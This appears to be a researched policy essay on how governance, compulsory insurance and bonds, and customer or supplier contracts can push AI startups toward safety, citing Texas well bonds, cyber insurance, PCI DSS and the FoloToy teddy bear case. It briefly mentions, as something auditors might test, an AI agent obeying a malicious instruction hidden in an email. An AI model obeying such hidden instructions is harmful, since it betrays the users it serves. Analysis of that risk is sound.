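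Public benefit corporation status gives directors some legal protection when they spend on safety. In the worked example, they could openly approve the safety programme for the sake of the retailers' customers, even though it would leave the owners $500,000 worse off. But courts rarely overrule directors of ordinary companies on such decisions either, and the law does not require a public benefit corporation to choose the safer course.

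An independent trust goes further because it can replace directors who neglect safety, but it is harder for a small company to set up. A fund that puts $20 million into an unproven startup will usually want a say over who runs it, and the startup has little bargaining power unless several funds are competing to invest. The company must also find trustees who understand its product and will spend time on it.

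Reducing investors' power without giving it to someone else leaves the founder in charge, and the evidence on fraud suggests that founders with few checks are more likely to deceive people. A more modest step would be to use the independent director many startups already have, who often holds the deciding vote when founders and investors disagree. If the company gave that director a duty to review safety and a right to see the test results, one board member would have a reason to speak for outsiders. But founders and investors would still choose the director, and could choose someone unlikely to object.

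Formal control may also give little real power if the company cannot survive without its investors. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which investors did not control, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. A startup with about a year's cash depends on investors even more, and a trust that delays a release may also have to find money for the company's next funding round.

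## Compulsory insurance and bonds

Unlike giving investors or trustees more control, compulsory insurance can make an accident more expensive for a startup's owners. A government can bar a company from operating until an insurer agrees to pay for the harm the company may cause, and the insurer charges a premium that depends on the risk. A bond is a sum that a company deposits, or pays another firm to guarantee, and forfeits if it fails to clean up or compensate for damage. Either way, the company pays now for harm that might appear years later, when the company may no longer exist.

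### How a premium changes the decision

Suppose the law required the startup in the worked example to carry $400 million of cover, enough to pay for a serious incident in full. An insurer that knew the true risk and charged only its expected claims would ask for

2% × $400 million = $8 million

without the safety programme, and

0.5% × $400 million = $2 million

with it. By spending $2 million on the programme, the founder would save $6 million in premiums. The remaining $4 million equals society's net gain from the programme.

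Under compulsory insurance, the founder's own estimate of the risk hardly matters. A founder who puts the chance of an incident at 0.4% would value the cover at $1.6 million and resent paying $8 million for it, but would still prefer a $2 million premium. Investors would now also want the programme if it caused no delay, because their fifth of the premium saving is $1.2 million and their share of the programme's cost is $400,000.

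Few startups would buy this policy voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses their owners would not bear. Even if the policy kept the company in business, it would be worth only $2 million to owners who knew the true risk, and $400,000 to the founder who believes the risk is 0.4%. Voluntary insurance therefore appeals least to companies with few assets and to founders who underestimate the risk.

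A cash bond does less than insurance to counter a founder's optimism, because a founder who expects no accident also expects to get the deposit back. The size of the bond is also limited to what the company can raise. Its main use is to stop owners from paying the money out to themselves before victims can claim it. A bond that an insurer guarantees is closer to insurance, since the insurer charges a fee and can turn the company down.

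### The Texas bond requirement

The most detailed evidence on small companies comes from oil and gas. An old well can leak into groundwater unless someone plugs it, and a small producer could once avoid that expense by going bankrupt. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all producers to hold a bond, effective March 2002. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measured the law's effects. Private insurers based their prices on a producer's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

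Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* describes data from state records on 10,489 producers, four fifths of which took in less than about $1 million a year. Each producer had to renew its licence annually, in a month the regulator assigned, and came under the new rule at its first renewal. During the first year, some producers therefore needed a bond while similar ones did not yet, and none could choose when the rule applied to it.

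The requirement added 5 to 7 percentage points to the share of producers leaving the industry that year, which would have been about 10% without it. The exit rate rose from 16.5% the year before to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of producers, but only from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth.

Oil and gas output from the smallest 80% of producers fell by about 5% once they needed a bond. Boomhower found no measurable drop when producers renewed their licences in other years. Many small producers also gave up leases, which are rights to drill on a piece of land. Among the smallest 60% of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands during the first year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For their high-quality leases, the figures were 12.8% and 3.9%.

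Environmental damage fell much more than output. An orphan well is an unplugged well whose operator is gone, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas.

| Outcome | All producers | Smallest 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing producers | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | −25% | −33% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% | No breakdown by size |

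Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, mostly through the risk to groundwater, but warns that this figure depends on strong assumptions.

The pattern fits the judgment-proof model, in which owners with little to lose take too little care. The rule changed most for small producers, who had been least able to pay for damage. The improvement came partly from better practice and partly because producers with the worst records left the market, with most of their production moving to larger firms with better records.

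The results for exits and output are the most reliable, because producers came under the rule at different times. For violations and blowouts, Boomhower compared the periods before and after June 2001, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Producers may have prepared early. Something else could also have changed at the same time, though other new state rules in those years were mostly procedural. Blowouts fell by 69%, or by 51% when measured against neighbouring Louisiana, so a wider trend may explain part of the drop.

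### When the bond is too small

Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). A company with 100 or more wells posts a bond of $250,000, as Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* explains. That is $2,500 per well for a company with 100 wells and $250 per well for one with 1,000, but plugging a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. Bonds covered a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, the Pulitzer Center (2021) reports. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that in 11 of 13 states, the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

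These figures are consistent with Boomhower's. He measured whether departing producers abandoned fewer wells than before, which could happen even while the bonds paid for only a fraction of the wells left behind. A small bond may still keep out the worst producers if producers cannot operate until an insurer accepts them.

A bond set well below the possible damage leaves companies with a reason to pass hazards on. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes research by Boomhower, Sarah Armitage and Catherine Hausman on four states, including Texas. It reports that large companies in those states transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. Utah now requires larger bonds from operators with more wells at risk of abandonment, according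 to EDF's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026). A flat bond for every AI startup would repeat the Texas mistake, because two companies of the same size can put very different numbers of people at risk.

### Why cyber insurance achieved less

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and data breaches. The market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a reliable way to check customers' precautions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a research institute in Washington. For years they relied on long questionnaires in which companies described their own security. CSIS concludes that insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it.

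Insurers sometimes made it harder for companies to learn from a breach. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in which insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because a written report could have become evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings lowered the insurer's likely payout but left the company less able to prevent another breach.

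Others judge cyber insurance more favourably. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits the questionnaires, and the discounts for good answers, with improving security in many businesses. CSIS itself writes that insurers' requirements largely determined companies' security practices while legislation lagged. Insurers have also improved their methods. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require certain protections, such as two-step login.

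Several differences from Texas could explain the weaker results. Texas producers could not work without a bond, so an insurer's refusal could end a business, whereas most companies could go without cyber cover. An inspector can see whether a well is plugged, and insurers could consult the state's records of violations. A company's security is harder to judge from outside, and hackers change their methods in response to new defences. A cyber insurer can reduce its costs by winning lawsuits as well as by preventing breaches. Laws that require companies to disclose breaches make relying on lawsuits less attractive, and Trout credits these laws with turning insurers' attention back to prevention.

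### The conditions for insurance to reduce harm

Insurance can also make companies more careless because someone else will pay for their accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues that insuring the leading AI developers reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. The insurer must be able to price the risk, observe the customer's precautions and bear the loss, and each of these is only partly possible with AI.

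Insurers have few past AI claims on which to base their prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study that has begun to fill this gap with 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, though businesses that merely use AI hardly appear in it. Trout thinks the lack of past claims matters less than insurers suppose. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation was roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. AI systems are also cheap to test by deliberately trying to make them fail. Trout worries more that AI systems change so fast that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's.

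Pricing does not have to be exact. In the worked example, the fair discount for the programme is $6 million, but the founder would adopt it for any discount above $2 million.

**Observing precautions.** If the insurer could not tell whether the startup was running the programme, it would have to charge the same premium either way. The founder would then save $2 million by skipping the programme, just as before. Premiums based only on a company's size and industry can still discourage it from expanding a risky product, as Trout points out, but they give it no reason to make the product safer. According to CSIS, the most basic problem with insuring AI is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. An annual inspection would also soon be out of date, because the product changes so often.

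An insurer that covered 100 startups like the one in the example would expect two incidents and $800 million in claims. If the risks were independent, the chance of more than five incidents, costing over $2 billion, would be less than 2%. But if all 100 startups used the same model and a single fault in it could cause every incident, there would be a 2% chance of 100 incidents at once, costing $40 billion. The average loss is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $40 billion loss. CSIS notes that no insurer has yet priced this kind of shared failure convincingly.

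Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The proposal would bar them from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would have too little independence to restrain the parent.

This proposal would largely exclude small developers, because an incident at the startup in the example would be too small to count as a catastrophe. A mandate that covered such companies would have to be much broader, and Trout considers broad mandates the worse option.

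### Delay and lenient insurers

Even if the premium reflects the true risk, the owners would still decline the programme because of the delay it causes. The programme costs them $12 million, including $10 million from delay, but saves only $6 million in premiums and protects about $1.5 million of the company's value.

An insurer could go further and refuse to cover the startup unless it adopts the programme. Complying would cost the founder $14 million: $2 million for the programme, $2 million for the premium and $10 million from the delay. The founder would accept this to keep a chance of success worth $80 million. But if a more lenient insurer offered cover without the programme for $8 million, the founder would choose that insurer instead. The lenient insurer would not be making a mistake, because $8 million covers its expected claims.

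Strict conditions therefore work only if every insurer or the law imposes them. This supports Trout's preference for a single specialised insurer or a mutual. Whether the delay is worth its cost to society depends on how much of the $10 million goes to a rival.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three versions. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from a company's general liability policy. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily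 injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not require it to, so many older policies probably still cover AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions have since spread through general and professional liability policies, and that many customers have not checked whether they are still covered.

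Losing insurance gives a rich company more reason to be careful, because it must then pay for accidents itself. A startup that could not pay for them has no more reason to be careful than before, and anyone it harms loses a possible source of compensation.

Specialist insurers are selling separate AI policies. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million in cover per organisation through the Lloyd's of London insurance market (Armilla AI, 2026). Its first policy covered legal fees and compensation when an AI system performed far worse than expected (The Decoder, *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*). In November 2026 Cowbell began selling cover for AI agents to small and medium-sized companies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Most companies still have not bought a policy specifically for AI, according to Erin Kenneally, who sells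 data to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

A few insurers have tied cover to safety. Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before insuring them, and Munich Re has itself tested a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, has raised $40 million for a security and reliability standard for AI agents that comes with insurance, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). These arrangements directly address the problem of observing precautions, but they are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents.

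The coverage available is also too small to change many decisions. CSIS puts the upper limit of specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage. The table shows what the startup in the worked example would pay at different coverage limits if insurers charged exactly their expected claims.

| Cover | Premium without the programme | Premium with it | Saving |
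|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $500,000 | $125,000 | $375,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| $400 million | $8 million | $2 million | $6 million |

A founder who judges the risk correctly already values the programme's protection of the company at $1.5 million. Adding $375,000 leaves the total below the programme's $2 million cost, but adding $750,000 brings it above. A founder who believes the risk is 0.4% values that protection at only $300,000 and would refuse at either of the lower limits. If the programme caused no delay, today's largest policies could therefore persuade some well-informed founders, but not the optimistic ones.

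### Companies that cannot pay the premium

An $8 million premium would take 40% of the startup's $20 million in cash and might keep it from starting. With the programme, it would pay $4 million for safety and insurance together, or 20% of its cash. A company that had raised only $5 million would have to spend 80% of that money on the same safety and insurance.

The rule is sometimes meant to keep a company out of the market. A startup with the same risks but only a 0.15% chance of becoming worth $2 billion would have an expected value of $3 million before costs. Even with the programme, it would impose $4 million of costs, with $2 million for the programme and $2 million in expected harm. Society would be better off if the startup never opened, but limited liability makes it attractive to its owners.

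The startup in the worked example is different, because its chance of success is worth $80 million. If it closed for lack of cash, society would lose far more than it gained in safety. Investors who understood this should be willing to provide another $4 million, but they might not if the insurer overestimated the risk. An insurer that put the chance of an incident at 10% would charge $40 million, twice the startup's cash. Insurers have good reason to charge more than their best estimate when a risk is unfamiliar, so they are likely to err in this direction.

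In Texas, the exits seem mostly to have served their purpose. Larger and cleaner producers took over most of the production, and some of the output that ended may have done more harm than good. Another company can pump oil from the same well, but some AI startups might be harder to replace because an unusual AI product may have no close rival.

Tying the required cover to the number of people a product can hurt would also give a small company a reason to release its agent to fewer retailers at first. If a smaller release cut the harm from an incident to $150 million, the premium for full cover would fall from $8 million to $3 million, or to $750,000 with the programme. A company with $5 million could then pay for the programme and the insurance, have $2.25 million left, and buy more cover as it grew.

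## Safety terms in customer and supplier contracts

Customers can make safety a condition of doing business with an AI startup, and so can the supplier when a startup builds on another company's model. Startups need these customers and suppliers to stay in business, whereas many can operate without insurance.

In the worked example, running the safety programme leaves the owners $500,000 worse off. If a retailer refuses to sign without the programme, the owners will agree to it provided the contract brings in more than $500,000 in profit. The founder who puts the risk of an incident at 0.4% thinks the $2 million programme protects only $300,000, so this founder would need a contract worth $1.7 million, but could then agree without changing that estimate of the risk. If the programme also causes the $10 million delay, the contract would have to be worth more than $10.5 million to the owners,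 and few young companies have a customer that large.

### A model of the AI supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supplier that rents out a language model to several competing firms. They could be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

1. The supplier decides how much to invest in making the model safe.
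2. Each firm negotiates its own fee with the supplier.
3. Each firm decides how much to add to the supplier's safety work.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

The supplier earns the fees and pays for running the model and for its own safety work. The firms earn money from sales and pay for production, the fee, their own safety work and any accidents. Each unit a firm sells costs it

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

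where k is the firm's safety investment and n the supplier's, both measured in training examples. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the supplier's general examples help a particular firm less than its own do. The number b measures the cost of accidents that training can prevent, β how quickly training prevents them, and a all other costs. Each firm tops up the supplier's work until the total reaches the level that is most profitable for the firm.

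In the main version of the model, the supplier pays nothing for accidents, and they do not harm its reputation. It still invests in safety because a safer AI model saves the firms money, and it can bargain for part of those savings through its fees.

Suppose 20 firms each want the equivalent of 100 safety examples, every example costs one unit of money to make, and n examples from a shared supplier replace √n of each firm's own. If the supplier makes 100 examples, each firm can make ten fewer. The firms save 200 units and the supplier spends 100, which is the best result for the group. But a supplier that keeps half of the savings would earn 100 and spend 100, so it would make no profit. Its profit is highest at 25 examples, when it earns 50 and spends 25. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more examples, but each negotiates alone.

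If the supplier underinvests in safety, the firms make up the difference and the products are just as safe. The products are less safe only when the supplier still does so much safety work that the firms add none of their own.

Competition has the opposite effect on the firms. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Because it ignores its rivals' losses, it aims for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β set to 1.

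| Competing firms | Safety level compared with the best for industry profit | Compared with the best for the industry and its customers together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% higher | 13% lower |
| 5 | 53% higher | 3% lower |
| 10 | 100% higher | 3% higher |

The last column leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so ten competing firms are not necessarily too safe. Competition also reduces profits, and each of the ten firms aims for about a third less safety than each firm does when only two compete.

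Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike, that accidents are fairly minor, and that no firm can use AI to drive the others out of the market. An extension with unequal firms gives similar results. The third assumption fits venture-backed startups poorly, since many of them hope to drive out their rivals.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Firms in the model pay for their accidents, but the owners in the worked example can lose only $100 million in an incident that does $400 million of harm. With β again set to 1, a firm in the model that bore only a quarter of the cost of preventable accidents would aim for half as much safety. Competition would not correct this, because rivals would ignore the same harm.

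Tsoy also considers making the supplier liable. Dividing the existing liability between the supplier and the firms changes nothing except the fees, because the supplier passes its share on to the firms. But this assumes that the firms could have paid. In the worked example, the startup would leave $380 million of harm unpaid. If the law made its model supplier pay that sum, the programme would be worth

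1.5% × $380 million = $5.7 million

to the supplier, which would then have good reason to insist on it. If the programme caused the $10 million delay, however, its total cost of $12 million would still exceed the $7.2 million it was worth to the supplier and the owners together.

Customers have a similar reason to insist on the programme if part of the harm falls on them. A leak of shoppers' records could reduce the retailers' sales and expose them to fines. If the retailers would bear at least about $33 million of the $400 million in harm, the programme is worth its cost to them and the startup's owners combined. But each retailer may leave it to the others to demand the programme, since it protects them all. If the agent instead damaged strangers' computers, the retailers might lose very little and have no reason to ask for the programme.

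A safety term in a contract works like a minimum standard. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what firms already do has no effect, while a higher one makes products safer unless it is so strict that firms stop using the AI model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak minimum could reduce safety. Its model had only one supplier and one firm, and Tsoy attributes the different result to its simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which no real contract has.

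### The card networks' security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) shows how well such terms work when a powerful industry enforces them. It sets rules for how businesses that accept payment cards protect card data. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but does not enforce it, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report*. Card networks such as Visa press the banks that process merchants' payments, and those banks press the merchants. The banks are contractually responsible for their merchants' compliance, according to Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program*.

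Before 2007, Visa mainly fined banks after breaches. That year it began fining them $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not proved its compliance, and it offered $20 million in rewards (insideARM's *Visa USA Pledges $20 Million in Incentives*). Banks could also lose discounts on card transactions at those merchants, as Digital Transactions reported.

The pressure seems to have worked on large merchants. The share of the largest American merchants that had proved compliance rose from about 12% in March 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007, which Visa credits to its incentives, education and fines. But Visa softened some penalties when it became clear that many retailers would miss the deadline, according to eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*.

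Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) reports that 95% of the 476 largest merchants had proved compliance with the card industry's security standard, compared with 67% of about 3,600 smaller online merchants. For the smallest five million, which handled about a third of Visa's transactions, Visa gave no percentage and called compliance "moderate". Mastercard's *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025) excuses some small merchants from annual proof of compliance if they install a set of security tools through their bank. An AI supplier could similarly offer small developers ready-made safeguards and ask for less paperwork from those that use them.

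A company can also pass an assessment and later fall out of compliance. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) covers organisations that had an interim check some months before their annual assessment. Nearly all had passed an earlier assessment, but only 55.4% met every requirement at the interim check in 2016, and 14.3% did in 2023. Most failures were narrow, with an average of 4.5% of required controls missing in 2023. Verizon attributes the low compliance rate in 2023 partly to the work of preparing for a new version of the standard. Organisations had the most trouble keeping up regular security tests, which only 47.6% did in full. AI startups may have the same difficulty because their products change often.

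It is less clear how much the PCI DSS card-security standard reduced breaches. Verizon reported in 2017 that none of the organisations whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant at the time. This is limited evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because around half of the organisations Verizon assessed failed their interim checks, and investigators look hardest for faults after a breach. eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) describes a Ponemon Institute survey in which 64% of compliant organisations reported no card-data breach in two years, against 38% of the others. A security vendor paid for the survey, and organisations that comply may also be more careful in other ways.

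Breaches and fines were rare in a study of 1.14 million merchants that Digital Transactions describes. In one year, 119 merchants had a breach, or about one in 9,600. Two respondents reported a fine after a breach, and the average fine was $18,500. Breach rates did not differ significantly between the largest merchants and the groups of smaller merchants in the comparison, although small merchants have a reputation for weak security.

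The evidence that contract terms can make companies adopt safety measures is therefore stronger than the evidence that these measures prevented harm. The card networks also had unusual advantages, because most shops cannot give up card payments and card fraud costs the networks' member banks money.

### What business customers can demand

Before buying software, large companies often send the supplier a security questionnaire. They may also ask for an independent auditor's report, reserve the right to inspect the supplier, and require prompt notice of any incident. GDPR, the European privacy law, supports some of these demands. For example, a retailer that lets a startup process its shoppers' personal data needs a contract that allows audits.

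Customer and supplier contracts can require safety measures even from a startup whose founder and investors care little about safety. These requirements could explain why startups with technology partners took more costly ethical steps in the 2021 survey.

Questionnaires record what a company says about itself, which cyber insurers found to be a weakness. An auditor's report is harder to fake, but a standard security audit covers things like passwords, access rights and backups. It may not show whether an AI agent will follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email. To find that out, the customer would have to ask for tests of the agent itself, and for new tests after major changes.

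Contracts also settle who pays for damage. Software companies commonly limit what they owe a customer, often to about a year's fees. A retailer that pays $200,000 a year might recover only $200,000, however much it lost. A large customer may negotiate a higher limit or none at all, but the startup in the worked example could not pay more than its $20 million in cash. Some customers therefore require suppliers to carry insurance. A condition that the startup must meet before it gets the contract is likely to do more to prevent serious harm than a promise to pay afterwards.

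### What AI suppliers enforce

AI suppliers publish usage policies that forbid certain products and uses, and they can close the account of a developer that breaks them. Suppliers have a lot of potential leverage because most widely used agents depend on a few companies' models.

OpenAI used this power in November 2025 against FoloToy, a Singapore company that makes a talking teddy bear called Kumma. The consumer group PIRG had found that the bear told users where to find matches and how to light them, and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules on protecting minors. It said these rules apply to every developer and that it monitors compliance, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). But OpenAI suspended the company only after PIRG had published its findings.

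FoloToy said it would stop selling its toys and audit the safety of all its products. The audit took a week (Landymore, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). The bear was soon on sale again for $99, and FoloToy said on its website that it ran on Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance (The Star, *AI teddy back on the market*, 2025). FoloToy also listed OpenAI's newer models among the options for the toy. OpenAI said in 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, so FoloToy may have misdescribed its product or found a way around the ban.

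PIRG later tested how suppliers check new developers. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for children, but PIRG found at least five toys on sale that were described as using them.

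OpenAI had earlier said that toymakers were responsible for keeping children safe. A supplier that neither pays for accidents nor fears bad publicity has little reason to spend staff time checking a customer that brings in a few hundred dollars a month. In Tsoy's model, a supplier might still improve its AI model because it can recover part of the cost from every customer. But checking one small developer mainly benefits the people its product could hurt.

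### How developers can avoid the terms

How well a supplier's threat to close an account deters a developer depends on how likely the supplier is to find a violation and how much the developer would lose. Suppose the supplier in the worked example requires the safety programme, and skipping it saves the owners $500,000. If losing the model would cost the startup $20 million, a 2.5% chance that the supplier finds out is enough to deter them. If the startup could switch to an equally good model for $1 million, the chance would have to be 50%. If the programme also caused the $10 million delay, skipping it would save $10.5 million. The supplier would need a 52.5% chance of finding out in the $20 million case and could not deter the owners in the $1 million case.

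Switching suppliers is easiest when their models are similar but their rules differ. A developer may also be able to open a new account under another name or misstate what its product does.

A supplier has almost no control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Some open-weight licences forbid harmful uses, and the supplier could sue a developer that ignored them, but it cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The developer also loses any monitoring that the supplier would have done.

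In Tsoy's model, the option of using an open-weight model lowers the supplier's fees without making products less safe, because the firms pay for accidents and want safety for their own sake. But a startup that cannot pay for the harm it causes may want an open-weight model because it comes with fewer checks. If the startup switches, it loses the supplier's continuing safety work and has to replace that work at its own expense.

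Business customers can still set safety terms for a startup that uses an open-weight model, because they can refuse to buy. A toymaker that sells directly to parents has no business customers, and few parents could ask for its test results or interpret them.
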